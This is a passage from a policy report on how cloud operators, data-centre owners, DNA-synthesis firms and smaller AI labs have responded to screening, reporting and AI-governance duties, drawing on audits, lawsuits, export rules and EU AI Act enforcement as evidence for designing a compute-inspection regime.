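Government rules can also prevent outside testing. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, report that compliance restrictions prevented tests at the domestic sites of Core42, an Emirati company. They did test FPT, a Vietnamese provider, and Ori, which has chips in London and Dallas, and found that neither had properly separated its customers on the internal network.

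### Order checks at DNA-synthesis companies

The ClusterMAX findings cover how well providers protect their customers, not whether they check who those customers are. Other industries offer better evidence on whether suppliers check their customers. Voluntary US guidance asks DNA-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, to look for dangerous sequences and confirm that the buyer has a legitimate need.

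For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered DNA associated with two controlled agents from 38 providers. Law enforcement knew about the test, and the supposed customer had no evident research need. Thirty-six providers shipped, and only one of those asked for evidence of authorisation. Esvelt (2024) stressed in testimony to a US Senate committee, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, that the companies had broken no law.

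Membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary group whose members agree to screen orders, made little difference to the outcome. Of the 25 non-members that received one version of the order, 24 shipped it. The other 13 providers received a different version, and 12 shipped it. The use of two versions makes the comparison imperfect, and Edison and colleagues did not compare large companies with small ones.

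Members were, however, better able to notice the problem. Several said afterwards that they had detected the controlled sequences but shipped the orders because they were legal, and that they could not ask for authorisation without losing customers to less careful firms. Their consortium had already asked Congress to regulate the industry. These companies were therefore refusing to bear a cost alone, like a provider in the cost model whose rivals stay out of inspection.

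Another study shows how hard it is to reach DNA companies outside the consortium. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) asked 56 DNA companies and related organisations for interviews about their checks. Thirteen never replied, 15 declined, 10 gave partial help or dropped out, and 18 took part. Fourteen of the 18 were members of the consortium, and another was the consortium itself. Research that depends on consent, including the ClusterMAX audits, mostly reaches the companies that are least worried about being examined.

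The organisations that took part ranged from laboratories with fewer than 10 people to multinationals. Only seven tested their own screening, and some did not know how to report a suspicious order to the police. The four newest companies planned stricter checks on average than the established ones, though their procedures were not yet final. This counts against the assumption that new firms are careless. German authorities already carried out both regular and unannounced audits of one company based there.

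### Identity checks by company-formation agents

Company-formation agents set up companies for clients, often entirely online. International standards against money laundering require that the authorities can trace a company to its real owner, so an agent should ask a new client for identity documents. For *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as a range of clients and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. The emails asked the agents to set up a company and to list the documents they would need.

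*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) classified replies as compliant or not based mainly on whether the agent asked for government-issued photo identification. Many agents did not answer, which could mean caution or just a full inbox. But agents refused risky-looking clients about as often as ordinary ones, so few seem to have been screening on purpose.

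*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,161 of these requests, sent to 1,639 agents in 176 countries. A substantial number of agents were willing to break the rule, and agents in the mostly rich countries of the OECD complied less often than agents in tax havens. Similarly, when a journalist set up two companies in 2012, the agent in Belize followed the identity rule while the one in Delaware asked no questions, according to Good Authority, a website on politics.

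One explanation is that rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their laws. By 2015 many havens had stricter rules on paper than those countries did. An AI provider's location may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct, and an inspectorate should not assume that American or European neoclouds are more careful than others.

Official ratings were also a poor guide to the agents' behaviour. Allred and colleagues compared that behaviour with the grades the agents' countries had received for adopting the standards. The grades explained less than 4% of the variation between agents on the rule about tracing owners, and almost none on the two other relevant rules. An AI regime that checked only whether each country had passed the right law could likewise misjudge how companies behave.

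A second round of emails in 2020 and 2021 showed no clear improvement, and possibly a decline, even though governments had introduced stricter rules since the first round. Findley and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also quote the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards, complaining that most supervisors and compliance officers take a "tick-box approach". An AI provider could likewise file every declaration on time while knowing very little about its customers.

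### What is known about identity checks at GPU clouds

The published ClusterMAX findings include no comparable test of identity checks. The criteria that SemiAnalysis sent to providers in August 2025 cover ease of sign-up but not customer verification. The Indian provider E2E Networks required identity checks before the testers could log in, and SemiAnalysis called the procedure "aggressive" in a very critical review. Careful checks therefore do little to improve a provider's place in the ranking, which buyers use to choose suppliers.

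Most computing power probably goes to customers that the provider knows. SemiAnalysis estimates that long-term contracts between businesses account for more than 90% of GPU rental by volume. The rest includes short rentals through websites, which are more like buying a company by email. Sending ordinary rental requests to all 209 providers would cost little and would show how many ask for identification, and at what order size.

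Resellers make the question harder to answer. SemiAnalysis checked who owned the internet addresses of the machines it rented, and at several smaller providers the owner was Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. On the marketplace Dstack Sky, the customer pays Dstack, which pays another marketplace, Vast.ai, which pays whoever runs the machine. In one test, the operator was apparently a company in Thailand. Each business in such a chain might know only the next one, so an inspector would have to follow the payments to find out which building a customer was using.

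### Inability and unwillingness

Poor security suggests that a provider would struggle to comply with inspection, but it is not evidence that the provider intends to hide anything. A company that cannot keep its software up to date is more likely to report the wrong number of chips by mistake than to lie about it. One way to tell inability from unwillingness is to remove the obstacle to compliance and test again, and all three groups of researchers did something like this.

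The GPU testers told each provider how to repair its faults, and every provider then made or confirmed repairs. A lack of knowledge or staff had apparently held most of them back. It is harder to tell whether providers that acted only after their customers heard about the problem had been unwilling or just busy.

Many DNA companies, by contrast, declined free screening software that was already available. Edison and colleagues also sent new orders to eight American non-members several weeks after law enforcement was due to speak to them, and all eight shipped again without asking for authorisation. In 2024 France publicised a legal duty to control some of this DNA, which gave companies serving French researchers a reason to screen, and many more of them then adopted screening tools.

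In the company-formation study, the researchers added a reminder of the international rule to some emails, chosen at random, and a warning about penalties to others. Agents in tax havens complied more often as a result. Agents in rich and developing countries barely changed their behavior, so ignorance of the rule was probably not their main reason for breaking it.

An inspectorate could use the same sequence with small AI providers, offering technical help first and reserving penalties for those that still did not comply. It would also need to watch providers that are willing to comply but poorly run. If one customer can reach another's machines, the usage logs may be unreliable, and the provider could host an evader without knowing it. The largest labs generally limit a neocloud's access to the systems they rent from it, so even an honest and competent provider may have little to show an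 inspector about its most important customer.

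## How data-centre and cloud operators have answered mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report covers every operator above its threshold, including those that would never volunteer for a security audit. Since 2024 governments have required, or tried to require, computing operators to report their electricity use, customer identities and chip locations. These duties fall well short of inspection, but an inspection regime starts from declarations, and an operator that won't report its power use is unlikely to let anyone count its racks.

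### The emergency survey of crypto miners

The clearest refusal came from cryptocurrency miners, some of whom now run or house AI chips. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, told miners to report how much electricity they used. The environmental group Sierra Club (2024) supported the survey because miners had no reporting standards, which left utilities and grid operators without the data they needed for planning. The survey covered Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, and Riot Platforms' site in Rockdale (KERA News, 2024). Core Scientific is also CoreWeave's landlord, so an AI inspectorate would have to deal with it too.

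Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency that wants companies to fill in a form must normally publish its plan, take comments for 60 days, and then allow 30 more days while the White House budget office reviews the form. The budget office can waive most of this if delay would harm the public. On 24 January EIA's administrator, Joseph DeCarolis, asked for a waiver for a monthly survey, according to NCLA's *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al*, a case summary by the legal group that represented the miners. The budget office agreed, and EIA announced the survey on 31 January. Answering was compulsory for 82 companies, and refusal carried criminal penalties.

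On 22 February Riot and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association it belongs to, sued the Energy Department, EIA and the budget office. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) quotes their complaint about "contrived and self-inflicted urgency". They argued that EIA had not shown what harm the usual comment period would cause, and that disclosing proprietary information would injure them irreparably. In a statement carried by Disruption Banking's *U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue Survey* (2024), the Council's president, Lee Bratcher, objected that the government was promising to publish sensitive business data.

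A federal judge in Texas granted a temporary restraining order, and EIA suspended the survey. *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) reported that the plaintiffs wanted the whole survey scrapped and accused the agency of bowing to political influence. They got most of what they asked for in a settlement on 1 March, which ended the survey after 30 days and the lawsuit after eight. The Block's *Emergency bitcoin miner survey off the table* reported that EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any answers it had received. Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle* adds that any future survey of miners must go through public notice and comment.

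The settlement left open whether the government may collect these data, since the judge never ruled on that and EIA could still try again by the slower route. One company and one association sued, so the case does not show that all 82 companies refused. Some miners may have answered before the order, which would explain why the settlement dealt with data already received.

Riot was also the least likely of the 82 to find the form a burden. KERA News calls it the country's largest bitcoin miner, and a company of that size can easily complete a monthly electricity form. It could also afford a lawsuit, and the withdrawal freed every smaller miner at no cost to them. The cost model doesn't allow for one well-funded operator deciding the outcome for all the others in court.

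Chemical companies resisted the Commerce Department much less, but the Department had its own statute and had consulted them first. EIA had a general power to collect energy data, an emergency waiver and a plan to publish.

### What the agency has asked for since

EIA's next attempt was much more cautious. In March 2026 it announced three pilot studies of energy use at data centres, with web surveys in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews around Washington, DC, and Northern Virginia (EIA 2026). It identified 196 companies that operate data centres in those areas and asked each to report on at least one data centre. The questions cover energy sources, electricity consumption, the site and its servers. Kearney, reporting for Reuters, says they also cover backup power and its fuels, and describes the 2024 lawsuit as the background to the agency's step-by-step approach.

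Companies could ignore the pilots without penalty. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for a compulsory annual survey, that the type of clearance it was using requires answers to be voluntary. In April Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the pilots covered only a fraction of American data centres. It also published EIA's commitment to develop a mandatory survey, with notice and comment, after the pilots, which were due to end by 30 September 2026. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* describes the planned survey as the agency's first mandatory national survey of data-centre energy use.

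The response rate among the 196 companies would be a better measure of willingness to cooperate than of compliance. A company asked about one site will probably pick one with good records if it can choose, and a company with no staff to spare for the form loses nothing by leaving it blank. The pilots could still give EIA evidence it lacked in 2024 that operators can answer the questions at a reasonable cost.

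A 2023 Texas law, Senate Bill 1929, requires crypto miners on the state's main grid to register with the state utility commission if they draw more than 75 megawatts and can switch off at least a tenth of their load. The legislature gave the commission this power explicitly, so a miner could not raise the objection that defeated EIA. At Epoch AI's ratio of 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a 75-megawatt AI site would hold about 65,000 H100-equivalents. An AI register with the same threshold would therefore miss most neocloud sites and every university.

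### Europe's energy filings

The European Union has the broadest reporting duty for data centres. Under its revised Energy Efficiency Directive, an operator must report each year on any site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power. That is roughly 430 H100-equivalents by the same ratio, so a site with only Princeton's 300 chips would probably be exempt, while a provider with 1,000 would not. The report covers energy efficiency, renewable power, waste heat, cooling and water. According to a guide by the trade association EUDCA, the first three deadlines were 15 September 2024, 15 May 2025 and 15 May 2026, and member states may widen the duty when they write it into national law.

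Filing is harder than the short list of subjects suggests. Uptime Institute, a firm that certifies data centres, explains that an operator needs a separate account for each country where it has a data centre. National coordinators control access and check quality. A neocloud with one site in each of five countries therefore needs five accounts and must deal with five coordinators. A hyperscaler has many more sites, but it can give the job to a team.

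Many data centres are colocation sites, where the landlord supplies the building and power and tenants bring their own machines. The landlord must report figures that only its tenants have. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked the European Commission to leave tenants' data out until 2026. It said operators did not know whether tenants could share even aggregated data with them, or how safe confidential data would be. An AI declaration would raise the same problem. A former crypto miner that houses a neocloud's chips can report its megawatts from the electricity bill, but it would have to ask its tenant for a chip count.

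In the first round of reporting, the EU rules let operators omit some figures if they had no system for collecting them in 2023. This was sensible for small operators, who were the least likely to have such a system. It also means that filed reports were not always complete, so counting them would overstate compliance.

The Commission published its analysis of the first round in July 2025. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, the technical report, compares the number of data centres that reported in each member state with the estimated total. The need for an estimate suggests that the authorities had no complete list of the sites required to report. Without such a list, an authority can't easily tell whether a site that didn't report ignored the duty or was too small to have it.

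IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* gives one figure from the analysis, a weighted average across the EU that covers only the sites that filed. If operators with good figures were more willing to file, the true renewable share is lower. An AI register would have the same bias, because honest operators with ordinary workloads would register first.

Confidentiality also worried European operators, although the EU handled it differently from EIA. The Commission keeps each site's data confidential and publishes only aggregates. It repeated this assurance in an email in February 2025, according to Uptime Institute (2025), but Uptime's comments on the process still list confidentiality among the points to settle. American cryptocurrency miners sued over data that the government meant to publish, while European operators, who had been promised confidentiality,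 asked for clearer rules and more time. The comparison is rough because the two groups also differ in politics and legal systems, but it fits the chemical industry's record.

Some operators have a further reason to file slowly. EUDCA's guide warned that the scheme might be the first step towards EU-wide performance standards or labels, and the European Commission has since announced a rating scheme and preparatory work on minimum standards. In December 2025, after two rounds of reporting, DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposed minimum standards as premature because the filings did not yet provide robust baseline data. The objection may well be right, but as long as poor data postpones the standards, the companies that supply the data would also gain from its being poor.

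An AI inspectorate could create this incentive by accident. If operators expect a chip count to become the basis for a cap on training, their easiest way to resist is to declare late or carelessly. This requires no open refusal and looks the same as disorganisation at an understaffed firm.

### Identity checks and cluster reports in the United States

Until November 2026, American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers both the controls and chemical inspections, had concluded in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note by the law firm Wiley, describes this history. A provider abroad could therefore rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that could not legally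 buy them.

In January 2024 the Bureau proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. That September it proposed requiring regular reports from companies that trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or owned clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

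The cluster reports and identity checks would have affected smaller operators very differently. The cluster threshold, the same figure as in S. 5616, would have exempted nearly every neocloud, but the identity checks had no minimum size and would have reached a reseller with a handful of customers. The cluster-reporting proposal was meant to carry out part of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but the government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Operators had good reason to wait before spending money to comply with any of these measures.

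Identity checks returned as a condition of chip sales. In January 2026, the Bureau published a rule in the Federal Register that allows some chip exports to China but requires the final recipient to use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Because buyers must accept the checks to get the chips, the government doesn't need to find every cloud company first.

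The US House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to a law firm's summary, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would give the Bureau explicit power to license remote access and penalise violations. It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The think tank IAPS supported the bill but argued in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly, which would leave some ways of renting chips outside the controls.

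A less strict bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Voluntary reporting suits a provider that already checks its customers, but one that doesn't would have nothing to report and no reason to start checking.

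### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted before Congress finished. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The rule controls the chips and not the cloud service itself, which helps to reconcile it with the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre starts doing this after buying its chips, its owner or operator must obtain the licence. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all check who their customers are, including indirect owners.

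The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in its arithmetic. It applies to one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores about 16,000 points, which makes the limit equal to about 750 H100s. A customer with that many would need about 390 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> training operations.

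The rule therefore covers far smaller operators than the 2024 cluster proposal. The 1,000-chip provider from the cost model would need a licence if it rented 750 of its chips to Chinese companies, but not if it rented them 700. A customer could also stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of four unconnected providers, although it could not easily use the four clusters for one training run. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. Any threshold gives operators a reason to split their computing power, and this way of doing so is lawful.

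Under the rule, a data centre that was already above the limit has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nobody can yet say how many have applied. Operators have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues to raise.

An operator that wanted to challenge the rule would have some grounds. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", and Congress was considering a bill to authorise this kind of control when the Bureau issued the rule. The Bureau also put the rule into force before taking comments, as EIA did with its survey of miners in 2024. But the export-control statute exempts such rules from the requirement to take comments first and from much of the usual court review, so the argument that stopped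 EIA's survey would be far weaker here. Many of the affected operators are also foreign companies that need American chips.

### Chip-location bills and Nvidia's conditions

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, comes closest to physical inspection. The House draft would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031. That would not pay for many inspections abroad, so most small clouds would probably deal with a form or software rather than an inspector.

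The recorded opposition came from the chip makers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has an interest in the bill's success. If his account is accurate, the public claim that tracking may be infeasible was partly a bargaining position, and similar claims by neoclouds deserve the same caution.

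The bill's prospects improved during the year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that it would probably join the annual defence bill with two others. The Senate banking chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's was the last approval needed. The version Faisal describes would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, and a companion bill would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. None of these measures was law by 5 December.

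Ahead of the legislation, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free chip-monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia also asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment on the lists and has not published the requirement.

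These conditions show that a supplier can impose something close to a declaration without any treaty. Pressure from Washington has evidently outweighed part of Nvidia's interest in helping independent buyers. The monitoring has limits, though. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country but never a building. Around Singapore, where the Malaysian border is less than 20 miles from the city centre, it may not even identify the country. The tool covers 100,000 chips, less than 4% of the number that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024 alone.

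### Size, legal basis and penalty

The table shows how operators have responded to each duty, or how far the duty has got.

| Duty | Basis | Cost of refusing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA's survey of miners, 2024 | emergency waiver | criminal penalties | fought in court and withdrawn |
| EIA's data-centre pilots, 2026 | voluntary | none | mandatory survey planned |
| EU energy filing above 500 kW | directive and national laws | set by each country | three rounds due; industry calls the data too weak for standards |
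| Cluster reports proposed in 2024 | executive order, since revoked | never applied | no duty to meet |
| Remote-access rule | export-control law | loss of future chips | in force; existing suppliers have until February |
| Chip Security Act | bill in Congress | none yet | expected in the defence bill |
| Nvidia's monitoring | supplier's condition | loss of supply or status | announced without a start date |

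A company's size is a poor predictor of whether it resists. The only operator covered here that went to court was the biggest in its trade, and the biggest chip maker's association led the opposition to tracking. Small operators appear mostly as members of associations or as companies that might not file. Size does affect how hard it is to file, since a small provider has fewer people to run several national accounts and less power to get data from its tenants.

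The legal basis for a reporting duty explains more about how operators respond. Miners sued over a short electricity form that had a weak legal basis, while operators who objected to the European filings argued about deadlines and secrecy, and the duty itself stood. The miners' lawsuit is only one case, from a state where the industry had an organised association and a sympathetic legal group, so it can't show that every rushed duty would end the same way. Operators may soon have other grounds for objecting, because some American states have passed right-to-compute laws that limit how far the government can restrict computing.

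Penalties worked badly when the legal basis was weak. The threat of prosecution did not make Riot comply, and it gave the Texas Blockchain Council a reason to describe the survey as a threat to free enterprise. Loss of supply is harder to challenge, because a provider can't easily get a court to order Nvidia to sell to it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A neocloud that wants next year's chips will probably install the monitoring software, but one that relies on second-hand chips can ignore the offer.

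## How smaller labs, universities and open-weight developers have answered AI rules

A developer that rents its chips has no data centre to register and no electricity use to report, so the duties on cloud operators barely affect it. The rules that apply to it concern its models. The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding, California and New York have passed narrower laws, and companies have signed voluntary pledges at international summits.

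Some forms of compliance demand much more of a company than others. Signing a pledge takes an executive a few minutes, though the company may later spend time or money keeping it. Publishing a safety plan or a summary of training data takes staff time and gives critics a text to hold the company to. Admitting an outsider, who might test an unreleased model or read internal records, demands the most because the company no longer controls what the outsider learns. Most of the public record on smaller developers is about signing and publishing, so it is weak evidence of whether they would accept inspection.

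### What European law asks of an open model

The AI Act sets duties for developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a model normally counts if training it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Princeton's 300 H100 chips could do that many operations in about ten days, so universities and smaller labs can train models that the rule covers.

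The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 of the Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and architecture, let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and not charge for it. Many models that people call open would fail this test. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the guidelines rule out such limits.

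The exemption ends when a model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, was under the limit. As training methods improve, an open-weight developer could match the abilities of a model at the limit with fewer operations and keep its exemption, unless the Commission designated its model.

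Universities have a separate exemption under the Act for models they develop solely for scientific research. A university that publicly releases a model's weights probably loses this exemption, since the Act treats a public download as one way of placing a model on the market. But the model would usually qualify as open source, so the university would need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary, which a research group with one capable administrator could manage.

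### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, which came out in July 2025, and signing it reduces a developer's paperwork. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover every general-purpose developer. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so a small lab that signs usually commits only to documentation.

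Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list later grew to 28 names and has since fallen to 21, plus xAI. The Commission has removed eight obscure firms, including Lawise and re-inventa, and added AI Studio Delta. It gives no reason for the removals. It may have concluded that the eight firms don't develop general-purpose models, so the shorter list is little evidence that small companies regretted signing.

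About 13 of the 21 are smaller companies. They include Cohere, Mistral, the German lab Aleph Alpha, the Italian lab Domyn, the French lab Pleias and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. Several publish their models' weights. Most are European and sell to European businesses and governments, so they have more to gain from good standing with the EU than a developer in California or Hangzhou does.

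Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* gives one smaller lab's reasons for supporting the EU code of practice. The company had helped to draft the code, and it valued transparency for building trust with customers and partners. It also praised the code's proportionality. This mattered in practice, because Aleph Alpha endorsed the transparency and copyright chapters but not the one on systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*. By then, it had moved from building frontier models to adapting other companies' models for business clients.

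Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. A well-funded lab does safety testing anyway, whereas a copyright policy and a public summary of training data could help rights holders sue. If that was xAI's reasoning, the company found disclosure harder to accept than safety oversight.

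Mistral and other European companies asked for a two-year delay to the EU's AI Act, which the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral then signed the Code of Practice. An inspectorate that had taken this lobbying as a sign that Mistral would refuse would have been wrong, at least about signing.

Meta was the only prominent company to publicly refuse to sign the EU's voluntary AI code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in a post that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Meta was then the best-known Western publisher of open-weight models, but it is also a hyperscaler with a large legal department. The Act still binds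 Meta, which must now demonstrate compliance without relying on the code.

No Chinese developer is on the list, although DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Their absence is weak evidence of their attitude to oversight, because they are used to government review. A 2023 Chinese regulation requires public AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Whether these companies would admit foreign inspectors depends mostly on the Chinese government, just as inspectors' access to a chemical plant depends on whether its government has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

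### The Commission's first use of its powers

Ignoring the code carried little risk in its first year, because the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Under the Act, access can extend to source code, but none of these powers includes a right to enter a data centre.

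Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. A lab with sales of €20 million could be fined up to 75% of a year's revenue, while Google's maximum is 3%. This makes the threat relatively larger for small firms. The Act does tell the Commission to keep fines proportionate, so a small lab would probably pay much less than the maximum.

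The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published on the Spanish site TIC's en la Web. One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models, and another covered copyright and transparency. The second set especially concerned developers that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or published no training-data summary.

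Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, would not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The code had at most 22 signatories, counting xAI, so if more than 30 developers received requests, at least nine of them had not signed. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, also writes that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, which implies that other developers received only the basic ones. Smaller developers were therefore probably among the recipients. Open-weight developers may have been too, since the open-source exemption does not cover the training-data summary.

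The replies are not public, so nobody outside the Commission can tell whether small firms answered later or less fully than large ones. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative, though his firm's income comes from clients that cooperate. The only companies the Commission is publicly known to have singled out are large. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

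The Commission will probably focus on the largest labs because its staff is limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each developer that received a request. A unit this size can read documents from dozens of small labs but could closely test the models of only a few labs, and systemic risk is a reason to choose the largest.

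### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The EU asked companies to sign a code that experts had drafted. Under the earlier Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies agreed to write their own rules. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them.

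METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 published frameworks in 2025, all from Seoul signatories. Two of the seven smaller labs that signed were on its list, Cohere and the American coding company Magic. Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI were not. Of the 13 larger or state-backed signatories, 10 were on the list, and the other three were IBM, Samsung and the Emirati government's Technology Innovation Institute.

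If size made no difference, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in 20. Sorting companies into smaller and larger is also a judgement. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42 of Abu Dhabi count as large here. The comparison still suggests that smaller labs signed as readily as big ones but followed through less often.

Cost may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, since Magic, a small start-up, published a framework and IBM did not. A lab that only follows the frontier may also see less need for a plan about intolerable risks. Four of the five smaller labs missing from METR's list, all but Inflection, publish model weights, which makes a framework awkward for them. A closed lab can promise to withdraw a dangerous model, but an open-weight developer can't take back weights it has published, so it has to act on its promise before release.

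### State laws and the university exemptions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned the promise to publish into a legal duty for a few companies. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework.

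New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 used training cost to determine which developers it covered, and excluded accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It is due to take effect in January 2027, so no developer has yet had to file under it.

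These laws have produced almost no evidence about smaller operators, because they exempt nearly all of them. A university with a few hundred chips would need decades to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it would fall outside the laws even without an academic exemption. There is little evidence about large companies either. Developers report incidents to California's emergency services office confidentially, and the law requires anonymised summaries only from 2027.

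The academic exemption in the 2025 New York bill depended on the activity (academic research) as well as on the institution, which is a useful idea for an inspection regime. A university cluster that rented spare capacity to a company might not have qualified. An inspectorate that exempted universities by name would encourage commercial users to move onto their machines, but if it exempted only academic research, someone would have to check what the machines were used for.

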